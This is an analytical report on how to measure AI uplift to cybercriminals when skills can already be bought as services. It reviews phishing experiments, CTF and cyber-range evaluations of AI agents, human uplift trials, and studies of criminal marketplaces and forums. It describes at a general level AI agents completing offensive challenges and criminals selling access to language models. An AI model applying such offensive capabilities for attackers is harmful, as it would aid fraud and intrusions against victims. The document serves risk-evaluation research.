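# Measuring how much AI helps cybercriminals who already buy skills as services

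## What is AI uplift, and what do tests of dangerous capabilities measure?

AI uplift is the difference between what a person or group can achieve with access to an AI system and what they could achieve without it. The term comes up mostly in discussions of misuse. Companies that build advanced models, and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. Hacking is one of the skills tested. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs.

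Such results are hard to interpret for cybercrime because much of it depends on trade between criminals. In this trade, known as cybercrime as a service, specialists sell or rent out tools, labour and access to compromised computers. A model can therefore pass a test of a criminal skill that its likely misusers could already get for a monthly fee.

Phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to get people to click a link or give up a password, shows the difficulty. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, ran an experiment with 101 participants in four groups. In the control group 12% clicked. Personalised emails from human experts got 54%, emails that a language model had produced without human help also got 54%, and a model working with a person got 56%. Against the control emails, then, the model adds 42 percentage points;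 against the experts it adds nothing. (The tie is a loose one. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 25 people, and a true gap of twenty points in either direction could have produced it.)

Many criminals could already rent phishing tools instead of writing their own emails or hiring an expert. The platform LabHost rented out phishing by the month until police moved against it in April 2024. Europol's *Organised crime online* (2025) describes a subscription that covered phishing kits, hosting for the fake pages and a campaign tool that let unskilled criminals monitor and control attacks in real time. Investigators uncovered more than 10,000 users. The fee averaged $249 a month, according to the news site The Record. LabHost sold fake websites and hosting rather than emails researched for one recipient, which is not exactly the skill that Heiding and colleagues tested. But it let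 people carry out phishing attacks they could not have managed alone, an effect that evaluators look for in AI models.

### Uplift and its baseline

Written out, uplift is a subtraction:

*Uplift = (what an actor achieves with AI and everything else within reach) − (what the same actor achieves with everything else within reach, but no AI)*

The baseline is what the actor could do without AI, using whatever tools, help or services they could already get. For a criminal with some money, that includes whatever is for sale. A tester who leaves out purchasable services will often overstate uplift by crediting AI with a skill the criminal could have bought.

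Testing only novices can also understate uplift. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and a ladder of resources and expertise leading up to it. A criminal who has bought most of the ladder may lack only one rung, and a model that supplies it lets the criminal succeed. The same model would leave a novice who has bought nothing far below the gate.

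Researchers use "uplift" in different senses, so two reports of it may be based on entirely different comparisons. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes several usages. A paper from RAND, a US research organisation, defines uplift as any increase in human performance from access to AI. AISI ties uplift studies to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out in the real world. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and when it does, it means improvement from one model version to the next, which involves no human user.

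Even among experiments with people, the comparison group varies. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such experiments. Some had given their control groups only internet search or non-AI tools, while others had provided human experts or alternative software. One interviewee said that a result is "always relative to something". For criminals who buy skills as services, a control group with an expert on call is probably the closest of these to what they would use without AI, and is also likely to show the smallest uplift.

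Baselines also differ in how much existing AI they include. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a baseline with negligible or no AI use, which suits an estimate of AI's total effect on crime. A company deciding whether to release a new model will also want to know how much it adds to the models criminals can already use. But a series of such comparisons can mislead, because each increase looks small while the total keeps growing. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem.

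Most uplift studies measure how much AI helps individuals. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a study from biology, where the same problem arises, points out that a threat model concerned with groups or institutions needs evidence about uplift to groups. A ransomware crew that outsources half its work is a group in this sense, and the help AI gives one member may not carry over to the whole crew.

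### From quizzes to human trials

Cyber evaluations run from question sets to experiments with people, and they become more realistic roughly in that order.

Knowledge tests ask a model questions and score its answers. They are cheap to run at scale, but Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, note that it is hard to write questions that a model cannot answer from memory and that still reflect offensive work. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, came closer to actual use with 100 prompts phrased as an attacker might phrase them to an assistant. The models mostly complied, with moderate accuracy. The test did not measure whether the person asking could have used the answers, so that has to be inferred. It also left out much of the crime. None of the 100 prompts fell under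 "resource development", the category in MITRE ATT&CK (a standard catalogue of attacker behaviour) that covers acquiring infrastructure and tools and where buying fits best.

A capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, is a security puzzle that the player solves by finding a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system. It tests practical skill rather than knowledge, and Rodriguez and colleagues describe it as the most common way to evaluate language models' offensive skills. Their own set had 50 unpublished challenges, so no model could have seen the solutions in training, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them in early 2025. Such results quickly become outdated. By April 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues had given a different set of challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models work on a computer by themselves, and it solved every one in under an hour, for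 less than $20 in total (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). Solving a CTF shows that a model can exploit that kind of weakness when it exists, but not how often real targets have it or whether anyone would notice the intrusion.

Cyber ranges are simulated networks on which testers can follow an attack through many steps. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, one range required a 32-step attack on a corporate network and another a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose log-linearly with the computing power a model could use while working, so each doubling of computing power added about the same amount of progress, and AISI saw no plateau. Ranges can test whether a model can link skills together, which separate puzzles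 cannot. But many ranges are passive, and Sperisen and colleagues argue that evaluations now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, although adding them makes a test far more expensive and its result depends on how good the defenders are.

Human trials measure uplift directly, by giving AI to some participants, withholding it from others and comparing the results. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at RAND for AISI that tested 157 people, half with AI and half without, on three end-to-end attack sequences. The estimated uplift for completing a whole sequence was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Claude Code later solved the same challenges. The trial measured how much the chatbots of 2025 helped people who did the work themselves, but within months people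 could also have a model do the work.

Trials with people are therefore more realistic than ranges in only some respects, since they include a human user but a less complete network. They also use students and professionals as stand-ins because, as Paskov and colleagues point out, nobody can recruit the malicious actors being studied. These volunteers differ from criminals in motives and constraints and, unlike criminals, those in the control group cannot rent a missing skill on a criminal market.

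### The attack chain and the criminal value chain

Many cyber tests take their structure from the attack chain, which divides an intrusion into seven stages: reconnaissance (gathering information), weaponisation (preparing the malicious code), delivery, exploitation (using a weakness to get in), installation, command and control (directing the compromised machine from outside) and actions on objectives, such as taking data. The model comes from a paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) of the defence company Lockheed Martin. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* was written with well-resourced, trained adversaries in mind, who ran intrusion campaigns over several years to obtain highly sensitive information.

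Unlike spies of that kind, criminals need to turn what they take into cash. The work this requires, called the criminal value chain, includes hosting, recruitment, customer service and moving money, as well as the intrusion itself. A paper on financial malware by van Wegberg and co-authors describes how criminal groups acquire, combine and align the parts of such chains. Not every part is for sale. Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018), in *Plug and Prey?*, studied commoditisation, the process by which a criminal skill or resource becomes a standard product that strangers can buy, and found it "spottier" than earlier researchers had assumed.

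The difference matters because a test may not cover the stage that limits a crime. Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked at counts of phishing attacks after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a programme that had given away free domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck, the stage whose cost or difficulty limits how many attacks succeed. Losing the free domain names seems to have affected phishing more than the new supply of fluent text did, and a test of email writing could not have predicted that. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede that the evidence is only suggestive, because criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools and the figures come from the first years of chatbots.

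### More attackers, more attacks, new attacks

AI can change crime by enabling more people to attack, letting the same people attack more often or more cheaply, and making possible attacks that nobody could mount before. A single score tends to combine these three effects. Rodriguez and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions, using "capability uplift" for the spread of skills to more actors, "throughput uplift" for speed and scale, and a separate category for novel risks from autonomous systems.

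Murray and colleagues supply some arithmetic for this. In their models, the expected harm from a type of attack over a year depends on four quantities:

*harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success*

New entrants raise the first factor, and cheaper operations raise the second. An attack that nobody could mount before needs a separate calculation. Doubling any one factor doubles the product, so a test that records only success rates can miss an equally large change in how many people attack or how often. Better skills can also raise the last two factors for criminals already in business. Murray and colleagues call the ability to go after larger and better-defended victims "target uplift".

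A market for criminal services changes each effect differently. Where unskilled people can already rent what they need, much of the widening has happened without AI. Sperisen and colleagues observe that attackers with little skill used to depend on malicious code from better programmers even to exploit known weaknesses, and that Claude Code can now write and run such code on demand. This is a new ability for attackers who had no supplier, while those who already had one gain a different supplier, perhaps a cheaper and more flexible one.

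When AI makes an attack cheaper, it still provides uplift over a market of criminal services if it undercuts the going price. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, tested automatically personalised emails on 7,700 people. The personalised emails drew almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, at about $0.03 per email. It made no difference whether a human or a model had written the generic emails. The gain came from tailoring the message to its reader, which a person could also do, but probably not at that price. If AI enables attacks that nobody could mount before, comparison with the market does not reduce the uplift, because no one was selling those attacks.

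### Validity

Validity here means whether a test score supports a particular claim about real crime. The same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Methodologists divide validity into parts, and Paskov and colleagues use three of them.

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Click rate, a seemingly natural measure of phishing skill, may not suit every kind of fraud. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply and the scammers waste no time on the rest. If Herley is right, a test that rewards convincing prose measures the wrong thing for that kind of fraud, though perhaps the right thing for a targeted intrusion.

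Internal validity concerns whether AI caused the difference between the groups. It can be weakened if members of the control group secretly use a chatbot, or if the developer updates the model during the study. External validity concerns whether the result holds for other people and settings. Most cyber tests are weak in this respect because they use stand-in participants and leave out defenders.

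The RAND trial supports the claim that chatbots available in 2025 gave its participants little measurable help in completing three particular attack sequences, but not the broader claim that AI was of little use to cybercriminals at the time. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues made the general point that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on untested pathways.

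A model's test score is weaker evidence of its effect on crime when criminals can buy skills from each other. If the model does well on a skill that was already cheap to rent, crime may change very little. A model that does badly may still help a criminal, who can buy the step it failed and use the model for the rest.

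## How much criminal work is really bought and sold?

In the 1980s and early 1990s, people who broke into computers mostly built their own tools. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes a small population of fairly skilled enthusiasts who met on bulletin boards, the forerunners of web forums, and committed few crimes, though some were very damaging. The web brought in many more people in the 1990s. These newcomers learned by running programs they barely understood, written by a much smaller group of experts.

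The tools were hard to use, so buyers also paid for help setting them up. As the tools improved, sellers found it more profitable to rent out access, with support included, than to sell the tools. This is how Hughes and colleagues explain the growth of cybercrime as a service since the 2000s. Different groups came to specialise in different steps of a crime, such as breaking into systems or renting out botnets (networks of infected computers controlled by one operator). Low-paid staff with almost no technical skill could run some of the automated steps. Hughes and colleagues think a key barrier to growth is now the "boring" work of administration, cashing out and managing customers.

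Members of a single gang can specialise, so specialisation alone does not show how much a stranger could buy. Two studies led from Delft University of Technology measured what criminals offered to strangers, one on anonymous marketplaces and the other on an open forum. Both found less on offer than talk of a criminal service economy suggests.

### Eight anonymous markets, 2011–2017

Van Wegberg and colleagues started from a question that economists ask about ordinary firms, which is when to buy something and when to make it. According to transaction cost economics, the answer depends partly on how specific the thing is to one buyer or seller. One seller's version of a commodity is as good as another's, so the buyer and seller don't need to know each other. Anything that is tailor-made, or that needs cooperation after the sale, is riskier to buy from a stranger, so criminals would be more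 likely to make it themselves, recruit someone who can, or deal with people they trust.

Anonymous marketplaces such as Silk Road and AlphaBay, both now closed, suited trade in commodities because they held the buyer's money until delivery, published reviews and enforced rules. Van Wegberg and colleagues reasoned that if criminal skills had become standard products, those products should have been visible there.

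To know what to look for, the researchers broke eight known ways of making money from cybercrime into their parts. These included ransomware (locking up a victim's data and demanding payment), click fraud and the resale of stolen card details. All eight needed some form of development, distribution, takeover of the victim's machine or account, and cash-out. Dividing these parts more finely gave 13 components.

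The data came from eight marketplaces between 2011 and 2017. Most listings were for drugs, so the researchers kept only the 44,060 listed as digital or miscellaneous goods. They labelled 1,500 of these by hand, added examples of the rarer components, and trained a classifier to sort the rest. Averaged over the categories, its precision was 0.78 and its recall 0.76, so in a typical category about a fifth of the listings it included didn't belong, and it missed about a quarter of those that did. These errors could distort the results for the smallest categories. The researchers estimated revenue by counting each buyer review as one sale at the price at the time. The result is a minimum, because a buyer may leave one review for a bulk purchase or none at all.

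| Component | Listings | Minimum revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-out | 12,125 | $7,864,000 |
| Websites, proxies and hacked servers | 664 | $286,000 |
| Email lists and spam | 550 | $97,000 |
| Malware | 310 | $58,000 |
| Phone services | 261 | $75,000 |
| Malicious phone apps | 144 | $13,000 |
| Botnets | 125 | $47,000 |
| Exploits (code that uses a software weakness) | 115 | $18,000 |
| Remote access tools | 105 | $16,000 |
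| Hosting | 20 | $1,000 |
| Customer support and two kinds of malicious web code | none found | none found |

Cash-out made up 84% of these listings and 93% of the revenue. The other nine categories together brought in about $610,000 in six years. The cash-out figures need care because the category was broader than its name suggests. Its best-selling groups of listings were computer-generated card numbers that pass simple checks, stolen cards with full details, and a mixture of money-making guides and recruitment of money mules, people who move stolen funds. Much of this trade was therefore in card details or instructions. Van Wegberg and colleagues point out that selling a guide is not the same as doing part of the work for the buyer.

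The table covers sales to other criminals, which came to a little over $8 million. Sales to consumers, such as a few stolen Netflix accounts or a fake identity card, added nearly $7 million. Another 6,310 listings, worth about $5.8 million, were custom orders, each for a single buyer. Some of these were for criminal inputs, but van Wegberg and colleagues did not count them as commodities because each was a one-off. These orders suggest that strangers would buy some made-to-order goods on these sites, perhaps more than the theory would predict.

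In several categories, the supply did not match what criminals needed. Scammers who work by phone want people who can talk victims into paying, but sellers mainly offered phone lines. A keyword search of the whole dataset found no customer support for sale, though ransomware groups need it to guide inexperienced victims through the payment.

Van Wegberg and colleagues checked their revenue estimates against one external figure. Their method gave about $223 million for all goods sold on AlphaBay, including drugs, over a period in which US prosecutors put deposits at about $450 million. The researchers thought the prosecutors' figure was slightly too high because some money was probably counted twice. Even if real sales were double the estimates, everything outside cash-out would come to only about $1.2 million in six years, compared with the FBI's figure of more than $1 billion for ransomware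 in 2016 alone.

Van Wegberg and colleagues concluded from this gap that criminals still found it hard to outsource some critical parts of the work. If anyone could assemble a ransomware operation from parts sold on these markets, they reasoned, its profits should have drawn in new entrants, and trade in the parts should have surged. Monthly revenue outside cash-out did grow, from about $5,000 in 2013 to $15,000 in 2017, but those are tiny sums. The argument assumes that new entrants would have shopped on these particular sites.

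### Eleven years on an open forum

Anonymous marketplaces suit products better than services. A buyer can pay for a list of card numbers and leave, whereas someone who rents a botnet keeps dealing with its owner. Forums allow more conversation, so *Measuring Cybercrime as a Service (CaaS) Offerings in a Cybercrime Forum* (Akyazi, van Eeten and Gañán, 2021) looked for services on Hack Forums, one of the largest and oldest English-language hacking forums.

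They compiled 28 types of criminal service from earlier research and defined a service by the seller's ongoing role. Renting out infrastructure, committing a crime for a fee and selling a product with lifetime support all counted, but selling a program and helping only with installation did not. Their data were the opening posts of about 1.1 million threads in the forum's market section, from November 2007 to December 2018. As in the marketplace study, they labelled a small sample by hand (662 posts) and trained a classifier on it.

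Akyazi and colleagues report evidence for only nine of the 28 types. Fourteen types never appeared in the labelled sample, and five others, including money laundering, appeared so rarely that the researchers dropped them before training the classifier. A rare service could therefore have appeared among the million posts without entering the results, so the finding is more reliable about which services were common than about which existed.

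About 172,000 of the opening posts, or 15.6%, offered or requested services. More than 60% of these were for botnets, artificial boosts to online reputation (such as fake views), or traffic, which included attacks that flood a website until it stops working. Malicious programs and similar products made up about 3% of posts. Online accounts were the largest category, at almost 40%. Many other posts had nothing to do with crime, such as one offering a wireless dog fence collar.

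Most services had roughly as many offers as requests. However, more than 70% of the posts about hiring a hacker came from people looking for one, while more than 70% of those about bulletproof hosting (hosting that ignores complaints and takedown requests) came from sellers. This may be because hosting had become a standard product and hacking skill had not. But the classifier often failed to recognise posts about hackers for hire, so the imbalance is only rough evidence of a shortage of hackers.

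Trading posts peaked at over 20,000 a month in 2011–2012 and then declined along with the forum as a whole. The share of posts about services stayed almost flat. Akyazi and colleagues took this as evidence against the common view that services were taking over cybercrime, a view that had shaped European police priorities. After police closed major marketplaces, they also saw no lasting shift of the kind one might expect if the traders had moved to the forum.

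Their record ends in 2018 and the marketplace data in 2017, so neither can show how far outsourcing has gone since. Both also give poor coverage of services with their own websites. The marketplace data had just 20 hosting listings, although hosting was plainly for sale elsewhere.

### Hard to outsource, or easy to hire?

A skill may have few listings on criminal markets because criminals cannot buy it, or because they can find it elsewhere. Van Wegberg and colleagues favour the view that critical parts are hard to outsource. Paquet-Clouston, García and colleagues (2022), in *Entanglement*, suggest that many of the jobs in a criminal operation need ordinary IT skills and little secrecy. Someone who translates a text or builds a website may not know what it is for, or may be able to deny knowing.

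Some of the evidence comes from earlier research. In three of five Dutch criminal investigations, criminals and IT specialists had begun working together in a legal business relationship. Studies of groups that stole from bank accounts found that core members recruited programmers and translators. In a study of the freelance platform Freelancer, about two-thirds of the jobs were legitimate, which suggests that many of the rest served purposes such as sending spam.

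Paquet-Clouston and colleagues then examined a large public forum for internet marketers, most of them Russian-speaking. They knew from leaked private chats that three of its users had helped spread banking malware through their websites. On the forum, these three behaved like anyone else in the trade. In 62% of one user's comments, that user was buying something such as website text, logos or code reviews. The researchers read all of the nearly 2,000 comments the three had posted and found no hint of crime.

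To see how common such connections were, they took the forum's users from 2017 and 2018 and searched for the same usernames on 38 forums openly devoted to cybercrime. Of 21,726 users with names long enough to compare, 1,557 (7.2%) had a match. The researchers call this a minimum because people often change names between forums, and the method did miss all three known offenders. But strangers can also choose the same name. Three-quarters of the matched users had posted ten or fewer comments on the crime forums, and a comment there does not prove that someone worked for criminals. The 7.2% shows that the two populations overlap, but it does not measure how much criminal work passed between them.

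The two explanations can both be right, for different jobs. Ordinary freelancers can supply web design or translation, so a criminal who needs either would gain little by advertising on a crime forum. Ordinary freelancers seem less likely to help ransomware victims pay, because they would almost certainly realise the work was criminal. Van Wegberg and colleagues suggest that this kind of job is hard to outsource to strangers because it needs continuing coordination among the criminals.

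A count of criminal listings alone is a poor guide to how scarce a skill is. Translation and victim support might both be absent from a market, translation because there are plenty of translators elsewhere and victim support because few people will do it for strangers.

### Trust and the market for lemons

Even where a skill is for sale, the buyer may not get it. Suppose half the sellers of a tool have one worth $100 to the buyer, the other half have worthless junk, and buyers can't tell them apart. A sensible buyer will pay no more than the average, $50. A seller whose working tool costs $70 to make then has to leave, while the sellers of junk can stay. Once buyers realise this, the market fails. The economist George Akerlof called this a "market for lemons", after the slang for a bad used car.

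Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep*, explain why criminal markets are especially prone to the problem. Sellers often cannot prove the quality of their goods, because a full account of how an attack works may let the buyer reproduce it without paying. Buyers therefore struggle to tell good products from bad ones, which economists call adverse selection. Buyers also face moral hazard, the risk that the seller breaks the deal after being paid. Neither party can go to court, and anonymity makes revenge difficult.

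Herley and Florêncio (2009), in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, used this reasoning to dispute the view that the underground economy was mature. Other researchers had pointed to chat channels where specialists sold stolen credentials in bulk for a small fraction of their face value. Herley and Florêncio replied that this "makes very little sense" and called the channels "classic examples of lemon markets", full of "rippers" who cheated the other participants. As their title implies, someone holding a credential that really gave access to money would have little reason to sell it so cheaply. An open market can therefore look busy and specialised even when people trade very little of use.

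The channels they studied were simple chat rooms, and some later markets have much stronger rules. In *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service*, Jeannot, Marion and colleagues (2026) analysed 491 threads, dated January 2020 to August 2025, from one such market on a large Russian-language forum, where people sell services that hide malicious programs from antivirus software. Buyers and moderators press sellers to trade through a guarantor, who holds the payment and settles disputes. Moderators can close a seller's thread until the seller pays a deposit, typically between several hundred and nearly two thousand dollars. Users also vote on one another's reputation, and new sellers offer discounts or free trials to earn those votes.

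These arrangements reduce the lemons problem without removing it. Experienced members of the forum thought that most sellers of this service were fraudulent or did poor work. This was an impression rather than a count, but they had money at stake. People who sell nothing also help build trust. When Jeannot and colleagues mapped who posted in the same threads, nearly all the best-connected users were buyers or other non-sellers, and some seemed to act as reviewers and go-betweens.

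The same study shows that some work needing continuing cooperation is sold as a service. Antivirus software catches up quickly, so the service is useful only while the seller keeps renewing it, sometimes daily. Offers range from single cheap jobs to subscriptions costing thousands of dollars a month. Other buyers had given up on the open market and were trying to hire a full-time developer, at salaries of up to $15,000 a month. They complained that the public services were slow and unreliable, or shared among too many customers. Criminals on one forum therefore either bought the skill as a service or tried to hire someone who had it, depending on how much quality and exclusivity mattered to them.

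Good rules may also distinguish forums where real trade happens from those where would-be criminals mostly cheat each other. Campobasso and colleagues compared 23 forums by searching them for 836 aliases of indicted cybercriminals. They called a forum successful if they found evidence that someone arrested for selling criminal goods or services had traded there. Successful forums were more likely to have administrators who stayed out of the trading, verified sellers and had a financial interest in keeping the market working. As the researchers acknowledge, arrests are an imperfect measure of success, since a forum without known arrests may still host serious trade. Police may also watch some forums more closely than others, which would affect the comparison.

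Evidence from outside a market can show whether its goods are real. In *Malware Finances and Operations*, Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley (2023) compared listings from a wholesale marketplace that sold access to infected computers, until the FBI seized it in 2023, with independent records of infected computers leaked from 14 malware networks. They selected 2,116 listings for victims with unusual combinations of online accounts and looked for the same combinations, in the same country, among the leaked records. They found 106 matches, or 5%, which shows that at least some of the goods came from real infections. The other 95% were not necessarily fake, since the leaks came from only some networks and mostly covered different dates.

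Nurmi and colleagues describe a chain in which one group infects computers, a wholesaler sells access to them, and retailers resell the individual accounts. The median asking price was $5 for access to a computer and $7 for a single account. Both lose value when victims change their passwords or banks block cards, so sellers need to sell quickly and in volume. This may partly answer Herley and Florêncio. A thief with hundreds of thousands of stolen logins could sensibly sell them cheaply even if many were good, because each takes effort to exploit and may stop working at any time. But these were asking prices, and a buyer could still have received something useless.

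### What the records miss

A marketplace that sells only one perishable product and has its own search tools is the kind of trade van Wegberg and colleagues warned their data would miss. Such a marketplace can be large. Nurmi and colleagues cite an estimate that one Russian market in stolen online identities had sales of up to $4,000 a day, which would come to almost $1.5 million if sustained for a year. By comparison, van Wegberg and colleagues put sales to other criminals in 2016 at a minimum of around $2 million, all of it on AlphaBay, the only one of their eight markets still in the data by then.

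Van Wegberg and colleagues also list subscriptions, affiliate schemes (in which members earn a share of the proceeds) and services in languages other than English as poor fits for the sites they studied. LabHost charged a monthly fee for phishing tools, so their data would have captured that kind of business badly. More recently, part of the trade has moved to messaging apps. *A Bulletproof Business?* (2026) attempts to detect and classify individual criminal infrastructure services on Telegram, where earlier research had sorted whole communities into broad types. Europol's assessment of online organised crime, *IOCTA 2026*, describes dark web markets and forums as more specialised, more fragmented and increasingly mixed with encrypted messaging.

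Takedowns make the trade even harder to track. After police closed Silk Road in 2013, sales of criminal inputs fell and then recovered on newer markets. Several of those markets disappeared around the end of 2014, and AlphaBay then grew larger than any of them. Van Wegberg and colleagues judged that such operations had a modest effect overall. By 2025, Europol was reporting that markets and ransomware groups were splintering and not lasting as long. A researcher who follows one site for years may therefore see a decline when the trade has only moved elsewhere. This could apply to the flat trend on Hack Forums, although Akyazi and colleagues argue that a large shift towards services should have been visible on a forum that size.

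Private deals are probably the largest gap in the public record. In every category of service on Hack Forums, at least half of the sellers' posts invited buyers to continue by private message or on a messaging app, so the record ends before anyone has agreed a price or delivered anything. Jeannot and colleagues likewise could see advertisements and complaints but could not verify sales. Counts of listings can overstate the trade because they include offers from fraudsters who never deliver, or understate it because they leave out sales between people who no longer need to advertise.

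Closed groups are even less visible, and there is reason to think they handle some of the most valuable work. Van Wegberg and colleagues' theory predicts that deals with a high risk of betrayal will move to small, invitation-only markets where participants know one another. They note, for example, that exploits on anonymous markets were mostly cheap and ordinary, while sellers of rare ones use specialised markets or private contacts. Other work never reaches any market. According to Riehle's summary of Europol's 2026 assessment in *eucrim*, some criminal groups now build their own infrastructure to avoid hosting companies' identity checks.

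How much these gaps matter depends on the criminal. Akyazi and colleagues point out that services can bring new people into crime only if newcomers can find them, which rules out secretive forums that run on personal trust. So the open listings, apart from the many that are scams, are a fair guide to what a beginner without contacts can buy. An established group can also use private suppliers, hire staff and give work to unsuspecting freelancers, and no public dataset shows how much it buys in those ways.

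## What should AI be compared with when a skill is already for sale?

A criminal who can buy a skill gains from AI only where AI is better than buying, for example because it is cheaper or faster, or because it removes the risk of being cheated. For that criminal, uplift is the size of this advantage, which can be far smaller than AI's advantage over working alone.

Besides paying the listed price, a buyer has to find a seller, wait for delivery, risk paying for junk, and get the product working. AI has similar drawbacks, including subscription fees, refusals, time spent on prompts, and wrong answers that a novice cannot spot. Hughes and colleagues point out that these drawbacks may be greater than those of older tools, such as ready-made scripts, that already fit into a criminal's business. On the forums they studied, people with little skill got little from AI coding tools compared with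 those scripts.

Published definitions of AI risk can include purchases but don't always mention them. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) defines AI's marginal risk as the threats it introduces or amplifies "beyond traditional attack methods", and then examines the seven steps of an attack. Buying a tool could count as a traditional method, but an analyst who looks at one technical step at a time could easily overlook it. In one of Murray and colleagues' scenarios, criminals buy login details and use them to steal data for extortion, so the no-AI baseline for that scenario already includes a market.

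### A worked example

Suppose a crime has four stages, A to D, which take someone working alone 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of money or effort. Only stage A is for sale, at 8 units. One AI capability does stage A for 2 units. Another reduces stage B from 30 units to 15. These figures are invented for illustration.

| | Working alone | Buying stage A |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost without AI | 100 | 68 |
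| Total cost if AI does stage A | 62 | 62 |
| *Saving* | *38* | *6* |
| Total cost if AI halves stage B | 85 | 53 |
| *Saving* | *15* | *15* |

An evaluator who tested people working alone would find that the AI's help with stage A was worth more than twice as much as its help with stage B. For someone who buys stage A, the same AI's help with stage B is worth two and a half times as much as its help with stage A, because the baseline is different.

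The reversal depends on how reliable the market is. Suppose half the sellers of stage A are cheats, and a buyer can find out only by paying. On average the buyer pays twice, so stage A costs 16 units and AI saves 14, almost as much as on stage B. If the product also takes 5 units of work to set up, AI saves 19, again more than on stage B. AI can therefore provide more uplift where the market is full of fraud than where it works well. Guarantors and deposits make criminal purchases safer, which reduces AI's advantage over buying.

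The column to compare against depends on the criminal. An established group with private suppliers is probably close to the right-hand column. A beginner who cannot tell real sellers from cheats may be closer to the left-hand one, even if both can use the same listings.

How much a saving increases crime also depends on how many people are just short of the money they need, which the example cannot show. Someone with 65 units to spend could not afford the crime at 68 but could at 62, while someone with 200 units could afford it either way and would just make a little more profit. The example also leaves out quality. If AI does stage A better than the product on sale, some of the benefit will appear as more successful attacks rather than lower costs.

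### When the seller uses AI

Sellers can also use AI, and their customers may then benefit without using it themselves. Suppose AI cuts the cost of providing stage A, and competition brings the price down from 8 units to 5. Each customer saves 3 units, half of what a criminal would save by using AI directly, but if the sellers have 1,000 customers between them, the total saving is 3,000 units. A seller with no serious rivals might keep the price at 8 units, and customers would then gain nothing unless the product also improved.

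Phishing shows how far a single supplier's product can spread. SiliconANGLE's *Barracuda report finds phishing kits doubled in 2025* (2026) reports that 90% of the high-volume phishing campaigns observed in 2025 by Barracuda, an email security company, used kits sold or rented as a service, and these kits increasingly included AI-generated content. The figure covers only large campaigns, where rented kits are probably most common. Microsoft tracked one such service that accounted for about 23 million malicious messages in November 2025 and around 11 million a month in February and March 2026. If its operators used AI to improve their product, the change could reach millions of recipients within weeks, even if none of their customers had heard of the model.

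AI could also increase the supply of skilled labour. Hughes and colleagues suggest that one programmer with AI could maintain many more projects and so work for several criminal groups at once. This would matter to buyers like those on the Russian-language forum who wanted a full-time developer. But Hughes and colleagues also suggest that unskilled sellers could flood the market with fragile products they don't understand. That would worsen the lemons problem and might make direct use of AI more attractive to buyers.

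Some sellers offer access to AI itself. Hughes and colleagues cite a study that Lin and co-authors carried out in 2023. It covered 212 services that sold access to language models for criminal purposes, and all 212 depended on eight underlying systems. A better model or a stronger safeguard in one of the eight could therefore have affected many services at once.

An ordinary trial with novices would miss nearly all of this, because neither group buys anything from a criminal supplier. Letting them buy would not fix this, because both groups would get the product that AI had already improved. In the example, once the price of stage A has fallen to 5, a buyer who switches to AI saves only 3 more units. A trial run then would find half the uplift it would have found before the sellers adopted AI, although AI would still have cut the buyer's costs by 6 units in total.

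The purchase baseline is therefore the right one for measuring how much a model helps a particular buyer, but not how much it affects crime as a whole. To measure the overall effect, an evaluator would also need to know how much the model helps sellers, how many customers they have and how much of the benefit they pass on. A model might give each buyer very little direct help and still have a large effect on crime by helping a few suppliers.

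### Doing without partners

Criminals also get skills from partners, especially for work that needs too much trust or cooperation to buy from a stranger. A comparison of stages leaves out the drawbacks of partners, who want a share of the proceeds, can steal from the group, and may inform on it if arrested.

Suppose a partner does stage C for 20 units and AI could do it for the same amount. A criminal who switches to AI no longer has to find a partner, coordinate with them or worry about betrayal, so they might prefer AI even if it did the stage slightly worse. A test that scores only the quality or cost of each stage would miss these benefits.

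Hughes and colleagues describe an extreme version of this idea in a hypothetical scenario they call the "Stand-Alone Complex", in which AI agents let one person automate most of the work that now requires a network of specialist services. They use the scenario to examine trends, not to make a prediction. Even in this scenario, they expect some human labour to remain, partly because improvised tools are unreliable. They also expect criminals to compete harder for infected machines, servers and payment infrastructure, which an AI model cannot simply write for them.

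They also suggest that someone might package such a system as a "crime-gang-in-a-box" and sell it on forums. The buyer would then need fewer partners but would still have to trust the seller, who could defraud them.

### From capability to risk

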